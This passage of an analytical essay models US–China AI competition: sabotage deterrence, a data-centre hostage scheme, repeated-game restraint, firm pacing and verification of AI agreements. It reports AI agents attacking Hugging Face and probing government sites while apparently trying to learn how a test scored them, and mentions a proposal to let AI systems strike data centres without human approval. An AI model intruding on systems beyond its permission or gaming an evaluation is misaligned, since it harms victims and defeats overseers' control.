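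Talking about such strikes is also risky. A reader commenting on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* objects that the strategy presents a desired outcome as inevitable, which may help bring it about. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a report in which the Washington think tank CNAS suggested strikes to prevent China from reaching AGI first, and criticism of the idea as reckless. The description is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of what CNAS recommended, but officials in Beijing could still read it as a sign of American intentions.

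### Data centres as hostages

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, proposed an agreement that relies on a similar threat. Its *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a scenario called Plan A, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan's centrepiece as a "verified slowdown" agreed by the two countries.

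The agreement relies on the threat of "mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would run only while the other side kept sending them an encrypted signal. If one side broke the agreement, the other would cut off the signal and destroy the data centres within its reach.

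The plan removes some of the obstacles to ordinary sabotage, because the targets are exposed and the rules are explicit. It also makes a breakdown more dangerous. Under the plan, AI software stops improving while computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033. Forethought calculates that if the agreement broke down then, AI could improve itself about 25 times as fast as it would have without the plan. At that speed, detecting a violation within days might be too late.

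Forethought worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, a state refrains from attacking because its rival would retaliate. Under Plan A, the same fear could stop a state from punishing a violation, because its own data centres would be destroyed in return. If the United States cheated in 2040, China could either race with more than half as much computing power as the United States or accept mutual destruction and be left with a tenth as much, counting the reserve chips each side keeps elsewhere. To prevent quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be a large part of the economy.

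China would carry out the threat only if it thought an AI beyond anyone's control was a greater danger than all these losses. The threat is therefore most credible when both governments already share the belief that makes joint restraint a stag hunt. If either government stops believing it, the threat weakens just when the agreement needs it.

Forethought, which is sympathetic to the plan overall, suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. A cheating government could then no longer count on human hesitation, but nobody would be there to question a false alarm, as Petrov did. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that exposed data centres, unlike survivable nuclear forces, could be lost at any moment, so in a crisis their owner would feel pressure to use them while it still could. By that argument,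 the plan strengthens deterrence in calm periods but weakens crisis stability.

### When an accident looks like an attack

A crisis could also begin by accident. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, sometimes enter systems that their developers did not intend them to access. If an American company's agents entered Chinese systems this way, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government.

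Agents have already done something similar inside the United States. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) attributed a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to OpenAI's own agents. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not discover its agents' likely role until the 20th. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly trying to find out how a test was scoring them. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

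None of these incidents caused a dispute between states, but they show that agents can mount a large, coordinated intrusion for reasons unrelated to the victim. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the US government could not have given China a reliable explanation for a week, because the company responsible did not have one.

A simple calculation supports Xiao's warning that a suspicious government is more likely to treat a malfunction as an attack. Suppose a deliberate American attack would certainly produce the signs that Beijing sees, and stray agents would have a 10% chance of producing them if there were no attack. If Chinese officials had put the chance of an attack at 1% before seeing these signs, they should now put it at 9%. If they had put it at 10%, perhaps during a confrontation over Taiwan, they should now put it at 53%.

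Publicity about accidents makes an intrusion weaker evidence of hostility. If the chance of stray agents were 1% instead of 10%, officials in the tense case would be 92% sure of an attack. But publicity also gives a real attacker a plausible excuse, and the victim knows that.

A policy of deterrence by sabotage makes the problem worse because it leads each government to expect cyberattacks on its AI projects. A stray AI agent inside a Chinese data centre would look like the first step of the escalation that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. Washington could warn Beijing quickly through the channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026, but this would help only if the company behind the agent reported the incident to Washington and if Beijing believed the warning.

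## When restraint can last without a treaty

A state can punish a rival for speeding up by speeding up as well, without resorting to sabotage. If each government expects the other to respond this way, both may prefer to hold back even though nobody enforces an agreement.

### The threat of racing later

Suppose the two countries played RAND's prisoner's dilemma every year, with a reward for racing, R, of 1.6 and a shared cost, K, of 1. Each gets 6 a year if both hold back, 6.6 if it races alone and 5 if both race. Suppose also that both follow a grim trigger strategy, holding back until the other side races and then racing forever. A country that breaks away gains 0.6 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. Breaking away leaves it worse off on average if the game has more than a 37.5% chance of continuing from each year to the next.

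Under strategic complementarity, a state can credibly threaten to race if its rival does, because racing is the best response to racing. In a game of chicken, the state would do better to keep holding back, and its rival, knowing this, would not believe the threat.

The threat of punishment also works only if another round may follow. If both states know which round is the last, nobody can punish a state for racing in that round, so both race. Restraint in the second-to-last round then earns no reward, so both race in that round too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Abraham and colleagues note that if the game has no known end, the "folk theorem" of game theory shows that players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation.

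That result is weaker for AGI, because the game ends when AGI arrives. The state that develops it first wins, and the loser may have no later round in which to respond. Even a very patient government gains little from future cooperation if it expects AGI next year.

### RAND's repeated game

Abraham and colleagues model this by having the two countries choose each round whether to hold back or race, until AGI arrives. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in a given round, and both countries collect an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. Each receives C if both hold back and D if both race, while a country that races alone receives F. When AGI arrives, the payoffs of the one-shot game apply.

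In the simplest version, each country chooses racing or restraint at the start and sticks to it until AGI arrives. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium if

((1 − p)/p)(R − K) < C − F

The countries can expect p/(1 − p) rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives, so the condition compares the gain from racing when AGI arrives with the interim returns lost by racing. With R − K = 0.6 and p = 0.9, they can expect nine rounds, and restraint has to yield only about 0.07 more per round than racing alone. With p = 0.5, they can expect one round, and restraint has to yield 0.6 more.

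However, a country that races alone could have better products and win more customers in the meantime, which would make F larger than C. In a prisoner's dilemma, the condition then fails at every value of p. In a stag hunt, it can still hold. If K is 3 and p is 0.9, for example, joint restraint lasts even if racing alone earns up to 0.16 more per round.

Restraint becomes easier if the countries can respond to each other. With a grim trigger, joint restraint holds if

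K + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)R + p(F − D)

The left side is the long-run harm from starting a race, which includes the shared risk and any lost interim returns. The right side is the benefit of a one-round head start, which brings R only if AGI arrives in that round, before the rival has responded. After that, both countries race and neither has an advantage.

If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, the condition reduces to K > (1 − p)R. With R = 1.6 and K = 1, p must exceed 0.375, the same threshold as in the yearly game. So two countries that would certainly race if they chose only once can hold back, as long as AGI has less than a 62.5% chance of arriving in any one round.

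The next table compares the two versions. The last column assumes that racing brings the same interim return whether one country races or both do.

| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round, p | Fixed strategies: how much more restraint must pay per round | Grim trigger: how much more racing can pay per round before restraint fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

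More time before AGI does not always help sustain restraint, as the last column shows. If racing has higher returns in the meantime, those returns can outweigh the shared risk over a long wait. As p approaches 1, the grim-trigger condition requires only that joint restraint have a higher interim return than joint racing.

A round in this model is best understood as the time a country needs to notice that its rival has abandoned restraint and respond. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each year. Restraint can hold if a country can respond within a year (p = 0.5), but it fails if the response takes two years (p = 0.25).

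The model also keeps p constant, whatever the countries do. Racing would presumably bring AGI sooner, making it more likely to arrive during the head start. Governments may also see AGI coming. If both know that p will soon fall below 0.375, they expect a race from then on, and the threat of racing deters less even before then. Stag hunts don't have this weakness, because restraint is an equilibrium even in the last round.

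### A model of pacing

In their working paper *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-maximising firms in an AI race with no finish line would slow down without government intervention. They suggest in a footnote that the results "might also apply to US-China AI competition", but do not develop the idea.

At any moment, each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how prepared institutions are, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk can grow as capability moves further ahead of safety. A pause does not remove this risk until safety catches up, because existing systems remain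 dangerous.

A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

The paper compares two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, what a firm does depends on its position:

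- Firms that are tied race while they are below the safety threshold and keep pace with it once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up.
- A firm that is behind races until it draws level.
- A firm that is ahead chooses the best time to slow down and let its rival catch up. It may first race a little further, or never slow down at all.

Suppose that α is 0.2, β is 0.1 and g is 0.5, that the firms discount future profits at a yearly rate r of 0.15, and that the risk is the same at every distance above the threshold. For tied firms on the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) and racing forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + h), where h is the yearly hazard. The table gives these values in years of current profit.

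| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Example | Joint pacing | Joint racing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β), here 0.05 | 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.07 | 10 | 8.3 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α, here 0.10 | 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | Only pacing |

If the risk grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the growing risk.

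Pacing is an equilibrium as soon as it is worth at least as much as a joint race, which in this example happens at a hazard of 0.05. A firm that breaks away gains no lasting lead, because its rival notices at once and follows at the same top speed. The firm then gets only the value of a joint race.

Ruling out racing requires a higher hazard. If a rival always races, a tied firm that slows down makes nothing safer, because the rival keeps pushing the frontier forward. A leading firm that slows down gives up its lead for only a short period of safety, which ends when its rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 by pacing until its rival draws level and then racing, and 0.3448 by racing straight away. The period of safety is worth more than the lost lead only when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

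Between the two cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. This range has width (1 − g)β, so it widens as each firm's progress does more harm to the other.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that a grim trigger can sustain pacing for a wider range of profit functions. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent joint pacing is possible exactly when each firm prefers it to joint racing at every point along the way. The limit on the hazard ensures that the firms would carry out the threat to race.

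A grim trigger is fragile in practice, because one mistake starts a permanent race. If there is a 10% chance each year that one side wrongly concludes that the other has broken away, restraint has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. The pacing strategy in the table is more forgiving, because a firm that has fallen behind races only until it catches up, after which both can return to pacing.

### How much danger pacing requires

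A yearly hazard of 0.05 adds up to about a 14% chance of disaster over three years of racing, roughly the risk that some leading AI executives say they believe in. But the hazard required for pacing depends heavily on how profitable racing is. If a joint race raised profits by 40% a year instead of 10%, the required hazard would rise from 0.05 to 0.20.

Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, because the firms give up less growth by staying on the threshold. With g = 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.02 and 0.04. However, if the risk starts at zero and grows steadily with distance, a racing equilibrium can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

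The firms also have to pause early enough. If safety is too far behind, they race because they would lose too much growth and be exposed to disaster for too long while waiting for it to catch up. In the example, tied firms facing a hazard of 0.07 pause only if safety can catch up within about 1.7 years. At a hazard of 0.12, they will wait up to 3.9 years. If safety research is already a decade behind, these firms would therefore not be expected to pause, even though the danger is greater.

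The most profitable form of cooperation is not always the safest. Between the two cutoffs, if α is larger than the sum of the hazard and the discount rate, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by staying on the safety threshold. They cooperate to protect their profits, so they may accept some danger for the extra growth.

### Progress that the rival cannot see

So far each firm has known exactly what the other is doing, but real companies test new models in private before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the delay. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the firm has built a lead it will keep.

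If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot last, however short the delay. Pacing can last with any delay if the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, it can last only if the delay is no longer than a maximum, which rises with the hazard. In the example, the maximum is about one year at a hazard of 0.055, two years at 0.06 and nearly five years at 0.07.

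Secrecy seems to do little harm in these figures because a year of secret racing puts a firm only half a year further ahead, which raises its profits by about 5% relative to having no lead. A lead might matter much more between states. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.5, a joint race still raises each side's payoff by 10% a year, but each side's progress harms the other five times as much as before. At a hazard of 0.07, the longest delay that pacing can survive falls from nearly five years to about nine months.

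Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, information about rivals makes disaster more likely. The results differ because teams in that model choose a safety level only once, whereas in the pacing model each firm can respond to what the other does, and the prospect of a response discourages both from breaking away.

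The pacing model probably also understates the harm from secrecy, because it treats internal systems as harmless until they are deployed. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not while serving customers.

### Whether a limited disaster would slow the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026), the economist David Tan argues that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would probably not persuade governments to slow down, though some people hope it would.

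In his model, the first state to deploy AGI pays an investment cost and usually takes the whole prize. If its AGI is misaligned, both states suffer the same ruin, so the risk cancels out when a state compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. The risk also cancels out in RAND's model when the rival is racing.

Suppose the investment costs 1 and AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. A state prefers to deploy first rather than let its rival do so once AGI is worth more than 1.25, however large the loss from ruin. If ruin would mean a loss of 20 for each state, deployment has a positive expected return only if AGI is worth more than 6.25. Between these two values, a state deploys at an expected loss because it would expect to lose even more if its rival went first. Tan and the Lowy Institute both call this range the "suicide region".

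Now suppose that an accident leads both governments to double their estimate of the loss from ruin to 40. The expected benefit of deployment then exceeds the expected loss only if AGI is worth more than 11.25. But a state still prefers to deploy first when AGI is worth only 1.25, so the accident doesn't change what the states do.

A greater loss from ruin could even make rival states hurry. Suppose each government thinks its own AGI would be 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. If the loss from ruin is 20, deploying first reduces a state's expected loss by 2. That is already more than the investment cost, so the state would deploy first to stop its rival from doing so, even if the AGI had no other value to it. If the loss from ruin is 40, the benefit of deploying first doubles to 4.

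In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, greater danger encourages restraint. The model does not include limited disasters, since any disaster ends both firms' profits for good. But a limited accident might convince both firms that the hazard is higher than they thought. In the earlier example, raising their estimate from 0.02 to 0.07 makes pacing possible. At 0.12, racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium.

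The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about what happens if a state waits. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate regardless, so waiting gives up the prize without reducing the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival can see restraint and reciprocate, so waiting can make both sides safer. In RAND's model, either outcome is possible, depending on whether the rival is racing.

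Tan says his model differs from RAND's in timing, because RAND's countries choose before the race begins while his players are already racing. This describes RAND's one-shot game fairly, but a race that has begun can still stop. In the pacing model, firms can slow down at any time. Whether restraint can last depends on whether each side still has time to respond to the other before somebody wins.

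Tan's discussion supports this reading. A state with reliable evidence that its rival was far from being able to deploy AGI could take its time and work on safety. Once both were close, a state that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system first. A limited disaster would therefore be more likely to produce restraint if it came years before AGI than in the final months.

The response to the accident would also depend on which country's system caused it. If a Chinese system did, American officials might conclude that all advanced AI was more dangerous than they had thought, which would be a reason for joint restraint. They might instead conclude that Chinese developers were careless, which in Tan's model is a reason to race harder.

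### Whether governments could do the same

Governments have some advantages over the firms in the pacing model. They would lose much more than profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the players took wider social losses into account. Governments also have more ways to reward or punish each other.

The pacing model has no finish line, which seriously limits how well it applies to rivalry between states. In the model, a small lead brings a small benefit, and the other side can always respond. If superintelligence gave its first developer a decisive military advantage, a state that successfully broke away might never face punishment. The situation would then be closer to RAND's repeated game or Tan's model.

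The pacing model also assumes that both sides can develop AI equally fast. American companies have much more computing power than Chinese ones, so China might not be able to keep up if the United States raced ahead, and its threat to race would worry Washington less. The pacing strategy also requires the leader to let its rival catch up. American officials who cannot say how large a lead would be enough are unlikely to accept losing their lead entirely.

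Root reaches a more pessimistic result about the United States and China, in a game where the harmful choice is mutual sabotage. Playing the game repeatedly makes competition worse until he adds the accumulating shared risks described earlier, even though repetition supports cooperation in the folk theorem. "Wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the option of a preemptive strike also make competition worse. A plausible explanation is that a state able to cripple its rival has less to fear from the rival's response.

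This makes it important that each side could survive being overtaken for a while. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In RAND's terms, resilience raises B, the value of second place. If B rose from 2 to 4, with A still 10, R would fall from 1.6 to 1.2. With K = 1 and no difference in interim returns, the grim trigger could then sustain restraint if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival could respond were below 83%, rather than below 62.5%.

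## Checking whether the other side keeps an agreement

A state can deter a rival by threatening to race later only if it can find out that the rival has started racing. Verification, or checking that another state is keeping an agreement, matters especially when racing is a strategic complement. Each state then holds back only if it believes the other is holding back, so better information about one state can change what both do.

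### What an inspection is worth

In RAND's stag hunt with a shared cost of 3, restraint is better only if a state is more than 53% sure that its rival is holding back. A state that is only 40% sure expects a payoff of 3.64 from racing and 3.24 from restraint, so it races.

Now suppose it can inspect the rival first. The inspection always clears a rival that is complying, but misses a violation 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the state's confidence after a clean result is

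0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.69

Restraint now has an expected payoff of 4.57, compared with 4.10 for racing, so the state holds back. A rival that was racing only out of fear then has less reason to race, and can gain confidence from an inspection of its own.

An inspection can miss many violations and still be useful. The table shows the highest miss rate at which a single inspection that finds no violation is enough for a state to choose restraint.

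| Confidence before the inspection | If restraint requires 53% confidence | If restraint requires 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | No inspection needed | 44% |
| 40% | 58% | 7% |
| 20% | 22% | 3% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |

The top right entry matches Katzke and Futerman's example, in which the United States is 80% sure of Chinese restraint but needs to be 90% sure. An inspection that found no violations would raise its confidence to 90% even if such inspections missed two violations in five. A government that starts out only 20% sure would need a nearly perfect inspection to reach the same level. Officials who agree on how well an inspection works can therefore disagree about whether it is good enough, because they began with different levels of trust.

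False alarms can lead a state to race against a rival that has kept its word. If inspectors wrongly accused a complying rival 10% of the time, an accusation would cut the state's confidence that its rival was complying from 40% to 9%, and the state would race.

Verification helps less in chicken, where a state that learns its rival is holding back has a reason to race, and in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a state races whatever it learns.

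### Why inspections can be dangerous for the inspected

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse unrestricted inspections because an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help plan an attack. States often say they refuse arms control because the other side would cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman consider this explanation incomplete, since a state could prove its compliance by allowing such inspections.

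In their model, one state can secretly arm and the other can monitor it. Let a be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one round, and t the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. The effort costs k, and G is how much better off the cheat is once armed than if caught. A deal saves the two sides S, the value that war or an arms race would destroy. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating if

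(a + t(1 − a))S ≥ aG − k

With a = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, monitors must detect at least 62.5% of attempts. If G is 25, they need to detect only 25%. G is larger under near-total disarmament, for the reason Aschenbrenner gives, so a complete ban on training powerful AI would probably need closer monitoring than a generous limit.

Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, a minimum that Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, because monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspections revealed nothing the monitoring state could exploit, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

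Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could see a battleship during the years it took to build. They failed to limit aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Britain opposed the inspections that aircraft limits would have required, because they would have shown how low its military stocks were.

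Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

Careful design can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The banned Soviet SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, which made them hard to tell apart. American negotiators devised a sensor for one Soviet factory that would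 show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so their explanation is important if it is right. But a few cases cannot show how often the trade-off was decisive. Vaynman's later book gives more weight to domestic politics. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, it argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

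Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. Some may lack it because they cover weapons that intelligence agencies can easily count, as the interwar naval treaties did. Uppsala's researchers instead see the lack of oversight as a political choice that leaves agreements fragile when trust declines.

### What inspectors of AI would see

AI computing falls between two extremes that *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes from earlier work on arms control. At one extreme, missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. At the other, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors have to look closely at plants full of unrelated commercial secrets. A cluster of thousands of AI chips is visible because it needs so much power and cooling, but it may run consumer products, research and military programmes side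 by side.

| What inspectors examine | What they could confirm | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing power a state has, and where | Supply bottlenecks and the location of military computing |
| Data centres | Whether a site is training models or running finished ones | Weak points that an attacker could use |
| Training runs | Whether a run stays within an agreed size | How a laboratory organises its research |
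| Internal models | Whether an unreleased system has dangerous abilities | How far ahead the state is, and which software flaws its models can exploit |

As inspections move from chips to internal models, they tend to become more informative but also riskier for security. A chip count gives little indication of how close a state is to superintelligence. Inspectors could learn much more by closely examining the state's best internal model, but this could also help a rival copy the model or plan sabotage.

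Daley argues that the trade-off can reinforce itself. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its compliance in doubt, so its rival demands more access. Better AI tools can make both detection and spying easier. Even a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. He therefore wants monitoring systems to reveal only whether a state is complying, a property he calls "filterability". Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined state.

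*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments keep AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. Cryptography is another partial solution, and it has supporters in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's trained parameters or its data.

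### The main methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a state declares follows the rules, and that the state is not hiding other computing. The table applies this distinction to the main proposals.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | How intrusive it is | How ready it is |
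|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | Registered chips that move or disappear | Smuggled or undeclared chips, and what any chip is doing | Fairly low, unless the chips can also be disabled remotely | Registers could start soon, but location checks need chips that both sides trust |
| Data-centre inspection | Forbidden activity at known sites | Hidden sites | High at sites with military users | Visits are possible now, but monitoring devices need more testing |
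| Monitoring of large training runs | Runs that differ from what the developer declared | Gains from better algorithms, or from more computing when a finished model runs | Very high without cryptographic protection | Small pilots |
| Interviews and whistle-blowers | Violations that many employees know about | Small, loyal teams | Moderate, but dangerous for the employees | Available now, with unknown reliability |
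| National intelligence | Large hidden sites, purchases and plans | Well-hidden sites and progress in software | Needs no consent, but the target sees it as hostile | In use now |

A location check can time how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. This does not help with unregistered chips. According to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*, in November 2026 Trump ordered his third crackdown of the year on suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. A register would also have to include chips China makes itself, which American sales records don't cover.

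China has a reason to distrust such checks if they come from American suppliers. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), a thinly sourced article, links Chinese scepticism to a 2025 dispute over American proposals to track AI chips and disable them remotely. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a remote off switch for use when inspectors cannot verify a chip's compliance. The switch would strengthen enforcement, but it would create a military weakness if a rival could use it in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

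Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use or intercept the traffic between its chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a simple power meter could detect at least 96% of training runs that an operator did not try to hide. They used simulated power data and have not yet confirmed the result at a real site. The draft treaty also proposes limits on how fast chips can exchange data, so that a site could run finished models but not train large new ones.

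Monitors could check a training run by repeating parts of the work on computers they trust and comparing the results. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team try to defeat its monitoring methods and publish the failures. Both companies have an interest in appearing ready. Amodo's pilot is also much smaller than the systems Baker and colleagues consider, which have thousands of chips running for months.

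Checking what an internal model can do is harder still. MIRI, an American institute that works on international AI agreements, says in its *Summary* (2026) that evaluating the most advanced systems' abilities remains difficult. An evaluator inside a laboratory could test models before their release, as Amodei has proposed. Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind public services, but current rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role during development, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

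Neither government gets the information it would need from its own AI companies to vouch for them credibly to the other. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing body has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. China has broad powers over its companies but spreads oversight across several agencies.

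Interviews and whistle-blower programmes need no new technology, so they would probably matter most if the two countries reached an agreement soon. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An engineer who reports a secret state project to foreign inspectors takes a much greater risk than one who reports a company to its own government.

### Whether several weak methods are enough

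Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network monitors, physical sensors, whistle-blowers, interviews and intelligence. Combining them can greatly reduce the chance of missing a violation. If three methods each miss half of all violations, and their failures are unrelated, only 12.5% of violations escape all three. Clean results from all three would then raise a state's confidence that its rival is complying from 20% to 67%.

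Every method that starts from a list of declared sites would miss a hidden data centre. If only two of the three methods still worked, confidence would rise to just 50%, short of the 53% the stag hunt requires. A good way of finding undeclared sites would then be worth more than two more devices at declared sites.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that cheaters will probably be able to evade the technical layers of verification until research makes substantial progress. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that checking AI work in data centres could become possible within a few years, with serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper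 by Chinese and Western researchers, says the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

In September 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks dismissed an agreed slowdown because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). That is a reasonable objection to signing a strict limit on training immediately, but a poor reason not to develop verification tools. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by nacicankaya, argues that the lack of robust verification is part of why people consider the race inevitable.

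The National Institute for Public Policy argues that governments cannot count and cap AI like missiles because it is a general-purpose technology. This is right about AI as a whole, but a treaty could apply just to very large training runs, which use equipment that inspectors can count. Governments would need to revise the limit regularly as developers learned to do more with the same computing power.

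How much certainty states require from verification is also a political decision. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections. An AI agreement might similarly cover visible training runs but leave out secret work on algorithms, which would make it easier to verify but less effective against a state determined to race.

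### Steps that a racing state would refuse

A state can also reassure its rival by taking a risk. Promises alone often fail because a state planning to race can make the same ones as a sincere state. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other with risky steps if they will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will. A step is informative only if a state planning to race would be less likely to take it than a sincere one.

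Suppose that both states will race unless one takes a step that convinces the other to hold back. Under RAND's payoffs, a state with K = 3 that wants joint restraint gains 3 from convincing the other, because its payoff rises from 3 to 6. A state with K = 1 that plans to race anyway gains only 1.6, because its payoff rises from 5 to 6.6. If the step itself reduces a state's payoff by between 1.6 and 3, only the sincere state will take it. Both would take a step with a smaller loss, so it wouldn't show that a state is sincere, and neither would take one with a larger loss.

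Some AI policies look cautious but are weak evidence of restraint. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes both governments restricting access to their strongest models, partly because each fears that the other could use them in cyberattacks. A state determined to win would also restrict access. The two presidents' understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions is weak evidence too, because neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

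Inviting outside evaluators to stay in a laboratory would be more informative. A state that is holding back would mainly risk its secrets, while a state that is racing would also risk being caught. An invitation is therefore good evidence of restraint, though the case of Iraq shows that a state can refuse inspection even when it isn't cheating.

The same step can also require a greater sacrifice from one country than from the other. A freeze on the largest training runs would hold back the United States more than China, which has fewer advanced chips. Chinese support for a freeze would therefore be weak evidence that China would accept restraint if it were ahead. China might send a more convincing signal by opening its chip production to inspection, and the United States might do so by supplying chips for a jointly monitored research centre.

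Scholars disagree about how often a suitable step exists. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, describe one school that thinks states must always assume the worst, and another that thinks peaceful states can find signals that are credible but not too risky. They note that little empirical work has studied how real states reassure each other.

### Why small steps can succeed where a large bargain fails

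In RAND's stag hunt, a state that chooses full restraint over racing gains 1.4 if its rival also holds back but loses 1.6 if the rival races. If the state thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will hold back, it therefore expects to lose 0.4 by choosing restraint.

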